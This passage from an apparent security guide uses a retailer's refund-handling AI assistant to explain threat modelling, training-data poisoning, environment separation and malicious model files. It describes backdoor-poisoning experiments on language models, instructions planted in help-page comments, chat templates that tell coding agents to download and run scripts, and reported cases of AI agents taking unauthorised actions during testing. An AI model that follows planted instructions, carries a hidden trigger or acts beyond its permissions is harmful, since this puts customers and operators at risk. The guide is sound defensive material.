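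Operators can legitimately choose to accept a risk. ETSI lets them weigh the cost of a control against their organisation's tolerance for risk, and acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after controls are in place. The retailer accepts the risk that someone could plant an instruction in a help page because only three web editors can change the pages and all of them use a second login check.

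### How far to trust the scores

Suppose the web department now lets customers comment under the help pages, and the nightly job copies the comments into the search index. An attacker no longer needs an editor's password to plant an instruction, so the team raises the likelihood of this threat from 1 to 4. Its score rises from 4 to 16, which moves it from joint last place to first. The refund limit still caps the payments, but it doesn't prevent a comment from making the assistant send customers to a fake payment page, which could also happen. The simplest control is to have the nightly job skip the comments.

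*LLM in the Middle* (2025) contains an example of the same effect. Its severity score for an attack that wastes a system's computing power rose when the analysts assumed that the attacker needed no special privileges instead of high ones.

The new ranking also depends on a guess. If the team had given the planted instruction a likelihood of 3 instead of 4, its score would have been 12, and undeserved refunds would still rank first. The retailer has no data to show which likelihood is right, because the assistant has never run with comments in its index.

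Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give very different threats the same score. After controls, undeserved refunds and malicious model files both score 5, although the refunds are a routine small loss and a malicious file could threaten the business. The numbers on each scale are only ranks, so an impact of 5 is not five times an impact of 1. The team should keep likelihood and impact in separate columns and discuss every threat with an impact of 5, whatever its combined score.

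A more detailed scoring scheme can make people's ratings more consistent. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested one, AIVSS, on threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. AIVSS averages two scores from 0 to 10. The first is CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. The second is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy and tool use, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiplied the average by 0.97 because they were assessing demonstrations and had not seen the attacks used on live systems.

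One rater scored all the threats, then eight other people from universities and industry applied the same rules to a selection of 25. Each of the eight rated 15 threats, filling in 21 values per threat without seeing the resulting score. Their scores fell in the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

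The raters agreed well, but on the easier part of the job. The questionnaire gave them all the same threats and a fixed system design for each, so they did not have to agree on assumptions like the retailer's about comments. They could also have agreed on the wrong band.

A small change in judgement can move a score near the edge of a band into the next band. The same study gives one threat a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5, which combine to give 7.2, just inside the "high" band that starts at 7.0. If a rater changed one factor from 1 to 0.5, the result would be 6.9, or "medium". A team that fixes only "high" threats would then not fix this one.

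### Recording, passing on and reviewing

Each row of the table needs an owner, a date and the assumption behind its score. The supplement's medium-priority task PW.1.2 is to track a system's security requirements, risks and design decisions. NCSC and CISA also expect teams to document the decisions they make when assessing threats. For the planted instruction, the retailer would record the assumption "only web editors can change help pages", so that a later reader can tell when the row is out of date.

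ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat modelling. Operators must in turn tell end-users. The message should describe the risk and its possible impact, and recommend a response. At the retailer, the machine-learning engineers cannot rule out a backdoor in the base model, so they report the risk to the operations engineer, who can watch for sudden changes in the assistant's behaviour.

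The retailer's customers are end-users too, but a detailed description of how to mislead the assistant would help fraudsters. Communicating the threat is required, while giving the detail is only recommended. The product manager could therefore tell customers that people may try to manipulate the assistant's answers, warn them never to enter card details in the chat, and explain how to reach a member of staff.

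The standard makes some reviews mandatory. Developers and operators "shall" address the security risks that arise when anyone adds or updates a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. The standard only recommends regular reviews, using the word "should". Booth and colleagues suggest periodic updates for later versions of a model and for models derived from it.

Read literally, the rule on settings would apply to every small adjustment. The retailer can deal with most changes in a few minutes by asking whether they create a new flow, cross a boundary or break a recorded assumption. A full review makes sense when the team:

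- changes the base model or fine-tunes it again
- gives the assistant a new tool or raises the refund limit
- lets a new source of text reach the model
- opens the assistant to a new group of users
- has an incident, or learns of an attack on a similar system.

The web department's decision to allow comments falls under the third of these triggers, but nobody on the team made that decision. The trigger works only if the web department knows it has to tell the team.

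### What comparisons of methods have found

Few studies compare threat-modelling methods for AI systems, and those that exist are small. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to one company's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They checked which categories in OWASP's Top 10 each method identified. Nine of the ten applied to the system. The AI-as-a-Service framework, an adaptation of STRIDE, identified threats in three of these and missed prompt injection. ADMIn, which is organised around attacks on data, models and inputs, identified threats in four. ThreatFinderAI, which has its own software and draws on ATLAS, also identified threats in four.

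The three did not identify supply-chain vulnerabilities, unsafe handling of a model's output, excessive agency (giving a model too much power), leaks of the system prompt or misinformation. Excessive agency is the retailer's most expensive problem and was the most common AI-related pattern that Shifat and colleagues found. The researchers analysed only the processes that use a language model and the data flowing in and out of them, which may partly explain why supply-chain threats did not come up.

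Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question. They had not used the methods themselves. Several wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their task-tracking system, which suggests they worried about the effort as well as the coverage.

*Beyond the Mandate* compares STRIDE with MAESTRO. The researchers had used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to the payments protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply STRIDE, once on each of five system designs. The tool produced 124 threat scenarios, which fully or partly matched 32 of the 48 threats and included nothing that the catalogue lacked. Two outside annotators judged the 16 unmatched threats to be valid and separate.

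STRIDE-GPT did best on attacks that involve false authority, matching eight of nine. It matched six of the ten attacks in which an attacker changes the meaning of what a user authorises, but only three of the seven that concern missing or misleading records. This last result is odd, because repudiation is one of STRIDE's categories.

The test favours MAESTRO, because success was measured against the catalogue built with it. It also cannot separate the limits of STRIDE from those of the language model, because no person applied STRIDE by hand. It is still some evidence that a team building agents should consider threats beyond STRIDE's six categories.

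### Language models as threat modellers

A language model can produce a long list of threats in minutes, which appeals to a team of eight with no security specialist. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which gives GPT-5 a system's diagram and documentation. They compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, an established program based on STRIDE. Both tools analysed two deliberately vulnerable applications, so the researchers could check the results against a list of known flaws.

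ThreMoLIA's threats covered 65 of the 70 known flaws (93%), while Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in a banking application's AI support assistant, a system much like the retailer's. The figure of 65 combines two runs on the banking application in which GPT-5 had extra documentation. Without that documentation, the total would be 53. The researchers did not penalise either tool for irrelevant threats, so the scores don't measure how much work it would take to sort through the results.

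Other tests have been less encouraging. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) asked eight fairly small models which STRIDE categories applied to six threats to 5G mobile networks. They tested 52 combinations of models and settings. Larger models generally did better, but were not reliable enough for threat modelling. Extra training on telecommunications or security text did not consistently help. Some answers included categories that do not exist in STRIDE or explanations that contradicted the chosen category.

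The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Adamov and colleagues measured whether a model could find threats, while Pourhanifeh and colleagues measured whether it could label threats that someone had already found. A missing threat matters more to the retailer than a wrong label. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* is closer to the retailer's task. It tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models produced plausible threats, including some not on the list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's work.

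However, experts' threat models may not be a reliable standard for evaluation. *Auspex* (2025) describes a threat-modelling assistant that its developers evaluated on eight real banking systems. The bank's specialists had already modelled the threats to all eight, but their practices were not standardised, so the developers could not treat their work as the correct answer.

The retailer's team should therefore draw the diagram and write its own list first, then ask a language model what is missing. The team is then less likely to accept a polished list without thinking about its own system. It should also check where the tool sends its input, since a diagram of the route to the payment system would help an attacker.

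### Common failures

Teams new to AI security often analyse the model and leave out the software around it. In the banking application that Adamov and colleagues used, only ten of the 63 known flaws concerned the AI assistant, so a team that looked only at the model could have missed the other 53. Neglecting threats to the model is also common enough to worry about. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), an earlier description of the same tool, warns that ordinary software security practices are likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to machine learning.

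Data suppliers are easy to forget because they rarely attend threat-modelling sessions. The retailer's engineers know how they clean the tickets, but may not know that an outside call centre types up telephone complaints, or that anyone can open a ticket without an order number. Either fact would change the likelihood of poisoning. ETSI requires developers to include data custodians from their own organisation when they decide what data a system needs. The retailer could meet that requirement and improve its diagram by inviting someone from customer service to the session.

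Some teams list threats and then do nothing with the list. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* argues that analysts should study countermeasures along with threats, since otherwise nobody can act on the result. At the retailer, a threat without a named owner will probably still be there at release.

Other teams do their threat modelling once, before launch, and never revise it. A year after comments had appeared under the help pages, the retailer's original table would still rank the planted instruction joint last. The tester can catch this by comparing the diagram with the running system before each release and looking for any flow missing from the diagram.

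## Securing training data and the training environment

The retailer's threat table gives poisoned tickets a likelihood of 2 out of 5. That score depends on how many of the 40,000 tickets an attacker would have to plant. Experiments since late 2025 suggest that a large archive offers little protection against backdoors. Size would offer more protection if an attack needed a fixed share of the data, say 1%, because an attacker would then have to plant 400 tickets in this archive and more in a larger one.

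### How little poisoned data is enough

In the largest test so far, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of every size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so at that setting the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

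Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but the attack did not work with 100.

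For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. For the smallest model, they made up 0.0035%. The attack worked about equally well on both, so its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

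The other experiment is closer to the retailer's situation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

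These results have important limits. Souly and colleagues had the backdoor produce gibberish because they could measure that during training, but gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also let the attacker write the poisoned examples freely and did not try to filter them out, although several hundred random tokens in a row should be easy to spot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the study does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest frontier models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

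Later findings are mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. However, further training on clean examples of better and worse answers disabled a backdoor planted at a rate of 0.5%. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier research in which the effects of poisoned pretraining data did survive later training, at poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor faded slowly under clean training, at a speed that varied with how they had inserted the poison.

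The retailer's fine-tuning is the last stage of training, so there is no later training on clean data that might weaken a backdoor learned from the tickets.

Some evidence also suggests that harmful actions are harder to plant than gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to make models insert an attacker's text when writing computer commands. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, nearly 30 times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for Souly's smallest model. On one test, a model with 600 million parameters followed the trigger in 3.1% of attempts after pretraining and 1.3% after the last stage of training. Results from such a small model may not hold for larger ones. On another test, which used ordinary prompts, none of the models produced the attacker's text after the later stages of training, so a tester who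 did not know the trigger would have noticed nothing.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) appears to contradict the constant-number result, but it measures general loss of quality instead of backdoors. If ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is roughly

Δ(ε) ≈ C × εᵃ

where the researchers fitted C and a to their experiments. A rise in perplexity from 10 to 11, for example, gives Δ = 0.1. The fitted values change with a model's size and how long it has trained. On this measure the share does matter, so an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything needs more poison as the dataset grows.

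The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guide recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. This should help against a general loss of quality but probably not against a backdoor, since a hundredfold increase in clean data barely affected the one in Souly's fine-tuning experiment. The agencies published the guide in May 2025, five months before that study.

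A fraudster could submit 250 tickets in a year by writing about five a week, which takes almost no effort. But a customer writes only half of each ticket, and the assistant learns its answers from the other half, the staff's replies. An outsider would have to get staff to give the wrong answer again and again. Someone with permission to edit the archive could write both halves, as the attackers in the experiments could. The retailer's team therefore keeps the likelihood for fraudsters at 2 and adds a separate row to its table for a dishonest employee or a thief with a staff password.

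### How web datasets change after publication

Developers who train on web data have less control over its contents, because some of it can change after a curator has approved it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and users have to download the images themselves, perhaps years after the curator looked at them. By then some of the domain names will have expired, and an attacker can buy one and put different content at the listed address. Security researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different things.

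The NSA puts the cost of controlling enough of a dataset to poison it at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, reports that about $60 could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images.

A curator can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every item. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Users compute the hash of each item they download and discard the item if its hash differs from the published one. They will also lose harmless items, such as a photograph that a website has resized, so the usable dataset shrinks over time.

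Wikipedia has a different weakness, because it publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times. In an attack called frontrunning, an attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, so the edit can get into the published copy even if a volunteer corrects the page an hour later. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Souly and colleagues trace the figure to a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, and say that much poisoned text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

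Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or hold back recent edits until someone has reviewed them. The only defense for users of the data is to choose a snapshot that a trusted party has checked. The agencies acknowledge that reviewers may still miss a subtle edit that looks valid.

Text from a general web crawl has no curator and no approved original to hash. NSA suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to control many of them. This could work for image captions, but most web pages appear in only one place, so applying the rule strictly would discard most of the text. The agencies advise organisations not to use crawled data they cannot check.

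The retailer does not crawl the web, but the developer of its base model probably did. NSA recommends asking model providers to certify that they did not knowingly train on compromised data. Such a certificate does not cover poisoned data that nobody has detected, which is one reason to test a downloaded model as well.

### Six steps for protecting the data

The retailer can do more about its own tickets. The three documents below recommend broadly the same steps, with different emphasis. Booth and colleagues cover three of the steps in practice PW.3, confirming the integrity of data before using it, and the other three in task PS.1.2. ETSI concentrates on record-keeping in principle 8.

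| Step | Booth and colleagues | ETSI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record source and time | PW.3.2: track provenance | 5.2.4-2 ("shall"): document the source of public data; 5.2.4-2.1 ("should"): include address and time | Keep a signed record that people can add to but not alter |
| Fix a version | PW.3.1: verify integrity before use | 5.2.1-2 ("shall"): manage versions | Hash the data; sign the original and every revision |
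| Restrict who can write | PS.1.2: prevent unauthorised changes | 5.2.1-2 ("shall"): secure the data | Classify data and control access |
| Screen for anomalies | PW.3.1: analyse data for signs of poisoning | 5.2.1-4.1 ("shall"): check and clean data | Detect anomalies before training |
| Hold back a test set | PS.1.2: protect test data too | 5.2.1-4 ("shall"): protect test data; no rule on separating it | Keep training and evaluation data from overlapping |
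| Keep the data | PS.1.2: consider storing it for later reference | 5.1.2-3 ("shall"): keep an audit trail | Store changed items as new entries |

ETSI explains that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If a developer hears of an attack on a website, records of the data's source and collection time can show whether the model was trained on data from that site, and whether the team collected it before or after the attack. ETSI's specific rule covers public data and so excludes the tickets, but ETSI also requires an audit trail for every dataset.

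For each ticket, the data engineer records the date, the channel (web form, email or call centre), a code for the customer's account and whether the customer gave an order number. Some old tickets will lack these details, so the engineer marks the missing details as unknown and screens those tickets more closely. If customer service later finds a group of fraudulent accounts, the engineer can look up which tickets came from them and which models were trained on those tickets.

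The data engineer computes a hash of the tickets as soon as customer service exports them, and stores it where people who can edit the tickets cannot change it. The training program computes the hash again and stops if the two differ. For a signed database, NSA similarly advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database if the signature check fails. When the engineer removes personal details, they save the result as a new version with its own hash and a note of what changed. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the tickets since the export, but customers may have put false information in them before then.

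Only the data engineer can change the team's copy of the data, while the machine-learning engineers and the training program can read it. NSA also wants whoever changes the data to sign the revision, so that others can tell an approved correction from tampering. These controls don't stop strangers from adding text through the ticket form, but the retailer can make that harder by leaving out tickets that have no order number or whose decision a supervisor later reversed.

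The data engineer can screen the tickets for groups with similar wording, many complaints from new accounts, and odd phrases that recur in unrelated tickets. NSA recommends approximate text matching and clustering for finding near-duplicates. The engineer should run these checks before removing personal details, because afterwards it may be impossible to see that one person wrote 60 of the tickets. Teams that deliberately add adversarial samples, as PW.3.3 recommends, should label them so that nobody mistakes them for an attack.

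Checking what the assistant would learn from the tickets may work better than checking their wording. The assistant can learn a false returns rule from a ticket only if the ticket shows a refund that breaks the real rule. The data engineer can compare all 40,000 outcomes with the payment records and the policy in force at the time. That would also catch honest mistakes by staff, which the assistant should not learn either.

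Customer-service supervisors should write perhaps 300 test questions, with answers taken from the returns policy. If the tester drew the questions from the tickets instead, the test set could contain the same poison as the training data, and wrong answers would look right. The tester should keep this test set where the rest of the team cannot edit it, and make sure no near-copies of the questions appear in the training data.

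This test can reveal a false returns rule but will probably miss a backdoor. Monitoring after release has the same weakness. The NSA suggests that abrupt changes in performance point to an attack and gradual ones to ordinary changes in the data, but a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses it.

**Keeping the data.** Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the training data can help identify the cause of some faults. NIST is considering broader guidance on the logs and provenance records investigators need, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For the retailer, keeping the tickets conflicts with the duty not to hold personal data longer than necessary. The retailer could keep the version without personal details for as long as any model trained on it is in use, and delete the original export much sooner. If a customer asks for a ticket to be erased,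 the engineer creates a new version without it and records the reason.

### What a random check can find

The data engineer might also read some of the tickets. Suppose that 250 of the 40,000 are poisoned and that anyone who reads one will recognise it. The engineer picks 400 at random. The chance that the first is clean is 39,750 out of 40,000. If it is, 39,749 clean tickets remain out of 39,999, and so on. The chance of missing every poisoned ticket is therefore

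(39,750 / 40,000) × (39,749 / 39,999) × … × (39,351 / 39,601) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. A quicker calculation gives nearly the same answer. Each pick has a 99.375% chance of being clean, and 0.99375 multiplied by itself 400 times is 0.081.

So the check would find at least one poisoned ticket about 92% of the time. On average it would find two or three and leave almost 250 in the archive, so the engineer should treat even a single find as a reason to search the whole set. At a minute per ticket, reading 400 takes less than seven hours, and reading all 40,000 would take about 670.

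The weak assumption is that a reader will recognise a poisoned ticket on sight. A reader would spot the random tokens in Souly's pretraining experiment, but a poisoned ticket could be an ordinary complaint with a polite reply, where the only fault is that staff refunded an item two days after the deadline. A reader who doesn't check the dates will miss the fault. The table shows the chance of missing all the poison when a reader would recognise only some of the 250 tickets.

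| Poisoned tickets a reader would recognise | Missed by a sample of 400 | Missed by a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 125 | 28% | 4% |
| 50 | 60% | 28% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A larger sample helps only if the reader can recognise a fair number of the poisoned tickets. The engineer may gain more by using the provenance records to decide where to look. Suppose 4,000 tickets came without an order number and all the poisoned tickets are among them. If a reader would recognise only ten of the poisoned tickets, a sample of 400 from that group would miss all ten about 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a sample of the same size from the whole archive. The engineer could guess wrong about the group, so some of the sample should still come from the rest of the archive.

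### Separating the environments

Checks on the data are of little use if an intruder can change it during training or replace the finished weights. Booth and colleagues give high priority to separating a team's environments (PO.5.1), so that a break-in at one does not give access to the others. The retailer needs three: development, where engineers write and test code; training, which holds the tickets and the expensive processors; and production, where the assistant talks to customers.

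ETSI requires dedicated environments for developing and tuning models, separated by technical controls. It allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments, so the retailer cannot leave a copy of the tickets on its production server. This rule is harder to apply to the chat logs, which start out in production and become training data later. A sensible reading is that copies may move from production to training but not back.

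The retailer goes further than ETSI by also keeping real tickets out of development. Engineers write code on their laptops using 500 invented tickets. The training server has its own cloud account, cannot reach the payment system and can connect to only a few approved internet addresses.

Secrets, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to identify themselves to other systems, can undo this separation. An engineer who pastes the payment system's key into a training script gives it to everyone who can read the script. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously scanning every environment for secrets stored in readable text. The retailer should keep its keys in a dedicated store that releases each one only to the program that needs it. The training program can receive a temporary key that lets it read one version of the tickets and expires when the run ends.

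Weights need similar care. Teams usually keep them in a model registry, which also records how the team made each version of a model and whether it is approved for use. An attacker who can write to the registry can replace the retailer's model. Task PS.1.3 includes storing weights apart from the training data, so that one stolen password does not expose both. Booth and colleagues also recommend, under PS.1.1, giving people only indirect access to weights, so that an engineer can send the model questions or start a training run but cannot copy the file.

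At the retailer, the training program adds new versions to the registry, and nobody can overwrite an old one. One of the machine-learning engineers must approve a version before the operations engineer copies it to production. The registry logs every attempt to read or change a file, and the log is stored where the people whose actions it records cannot delete entries.

Someone also has to notice unusual activity in the logs. Task PO.5.3 recommends automatic alerts when activity involving a model passes a chosen level of risk. The retailer could begin with one alert for any download of the full weights and another for when any program other than the training run reads the tickets. Both events should be rare enough for the operations engineer to investigate each one.

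A model that can take actions can itself breach the separation during testing. A security company's co-founder writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that between July and October 2026 four leading AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, about half of which affected outside parties. On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. According to the National Law Review, these include least-privilege access, monitoring that agents cannot interfere with, and preserving weights and logs as evidence. The retailer's agent has only the refund tool, so a simple precaution is to connect that tool to an imitation payment system during tests.

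### The cost to researchers' speed

None of the three documents estimates how much time these controls take. Booth and colleagues describe building models as "much more of an art than an exact science", with many rounds of trial and error, so even a short delay adds up if it affects every attempt. If each of the retailer's two machine-learning engineers ran ten small experiments a week and waited half an hour for approval of each one, together they would lose ten hours a week.

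Strict rules can also make security worse. An engineer who has to wait two days for access to the tickets may keep a private copy to avoid asking again, and that copy will have no hash, access log or deletion date. But a team that drops the controls to save time may have to repeat a training run because it cannot tell which data went into the last one. Records of data and settings also help researchers reproduce good results.

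Booth and colleagues write that automated tools should ideally do most of the work of securing a model's development. This suggests automating routine steps and waiting for a person's approval only where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse. Computing a hash, scanning for secrets and logging access take little or none of an engineer's time, so teams can do them on every run.

The retailer's engineers can therefore experiment freely with invented tickets. They can also train on the approved version of the real tickets without asking anyone, as long as they stay on the training server. They need a colleague's approval to bring in new data, copy weights out of the registry or put a model into production, which happens perhaps twice a month. If an urgent fault requires wider access, the operations engineer can grant access that expires automatically after a day.

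A company that trains its own frontier model would probably accept more delay, because it cannot recall stolen weights and an attacker who has them avoids the cost of training. The retailer's base weights are public and its fine-tuning run is cheap to repeat, so it has less to lose from theft of the model itself. It should save its strictest rules for the tickets and for any weights that may have memorised customers' details.

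## Checking models and software that come from outside

The retailer's data engineer can trace most of the 40,000 tickets to a source. The machine-learning engineers know much less about the base model, which they download from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The model's developer uploads the files to a repository, a folder under their account. An attacker could interfere at several points between the developer and the retailer's production server.

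| Part | What an attacker could do | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account | Steal its password, or open an account with a similar name | Follow the link on the developer's own website |
| Weights file | Replace it, or hide a program in it | Check the signature or hash; choose a format that holds only data |
| Settings and chat template | Add instructions to every prompt, or make the loader fetch extra code | Read both before use |
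| Loading scripts | Supply one that installs malware | Never run scripts from a model repository |
| Libraries | Publish a malicious version | Fix the exact version and hash of each package |
| Adapter weights | Add hidden behaviour to a clean model | Repeat every check made on the base model |
| Hosting service | Break in and change stored files | Check a signature made by the publisher, not the host |

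The chat template is a short script that combines the system prompt and the customer's message into the model's input text. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. Engineers may check an adapter less carefully because it is small, but Booth and colleagues include adapters in PW.4.4, their high-priority task on acquired components.

### Why opening some files runs code

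Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loader runs them in order. Some instructions fetch a function by name and others call it. Libraries need this to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs commands on the computer while the file is loading, before anyone has used the model.

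Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights and their names, types and shapes. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, consider the format secure and cite two independent audits. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, also stores data rather than instructions.

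Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, partly because its sample included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Most new models seem to use safer formats, but many older pickle files remain available. Some repositories contain both pickle files and safer formats, and people who fine-tune a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file containing their training settings. The retailer's engineers should download only the files they need.

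A model repository can be dangerous even if its weights file is safe. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose settings file pointed to the attacker's own Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the code ran before any weights loaded if the user had allowed the loader to run code from the repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 related repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. The retailer should leave the loader's permission to run repository code switched off. It should also keep its libraries up to date, because ordinary software flaws can let a model run code. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported one such flaw in June.

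### What scanners catch and miss

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. Most scanners compare the functions the file would import with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Qin and colleagues tested three of these scanners and their own tool, DITTO, on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could read.

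| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

ModelScan's miss rate of 8.4% understates how many malicious files could get through. It passed seven of the 92 malicious files as safe, but seven is 8.4% of about 83, so the rate must leave out nine files that it failed to read. A team that let unread files through would have accepted 16 of the 92, or 17%.

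Hugging Face scans models with PickleScan, but attackers have got past it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that apparently stayed on the site for more than eight months. PickleScan reported an error in the damaged files but did not detect the dangerous functions in them. Hugging Face has since improved the scanner, but a team should still reject any file that makes its own scanner fail.

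DITTO does better because it follows how a file uses each function, then uses a language model to judge whether that use looks malicious. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. When the researchers switched from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The researchers also built the benchmark themselves, so an independent test might give worse results.

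False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. In November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones (Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). All five were among the 226,310 repositories that held GGUF files, a rate of about one in 45,000. The scan looked for hidden programs and suspicious templates, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. If one pickle file in 10,000 were malicious, a scanner with PickleScan's false-alarm rate would flag about 2,870 harmless files for every malicious one. Engineers who see that many false alarms will soon ignore them. Hugging Face's own scans had labelled 21 of 8,859 files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

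Restricting what the loader can do is safer than relying on a scanner. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, has a "weights-only" mode that blocks any function outside a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked every malicious model but also rejected 95 harmless ones (37.7%). Their own loader, PickleBall, builds a separate list of approved functions for each library. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, and it rejected 51 harmless ones (20.2%). The scanner ModelScan missed nine of the same 84.

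Some libraries turn off weights-only mode so that their models will load, which leaves users with only a scanner for protection. The retailer can avoid this problem by refusing pickle files, because many language models are available in safetensors format.

### Three incidents in 2026

The largest recent incidents did not depend on pickle. In May 2026 someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, into a repository under a different account. The page included instructions to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The fake became the top trending model on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, thought the attackers had almost certainly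 inflated the count, so it is not a reliable measure of how many people were affected. Users who followed a link from OpenAI's website would have reached the real model. HiddenLayer advised anyone who ran the script to treat the computer as fully compromised and replace every password and key stored on it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

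Attackers used the chat templates of the five models found in November to target users. In two of the models, they had attached a Windows program to the end of the GGUF file, where loading software does not read it. They later changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command that would extract and start the program. The other three templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script (ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026)).

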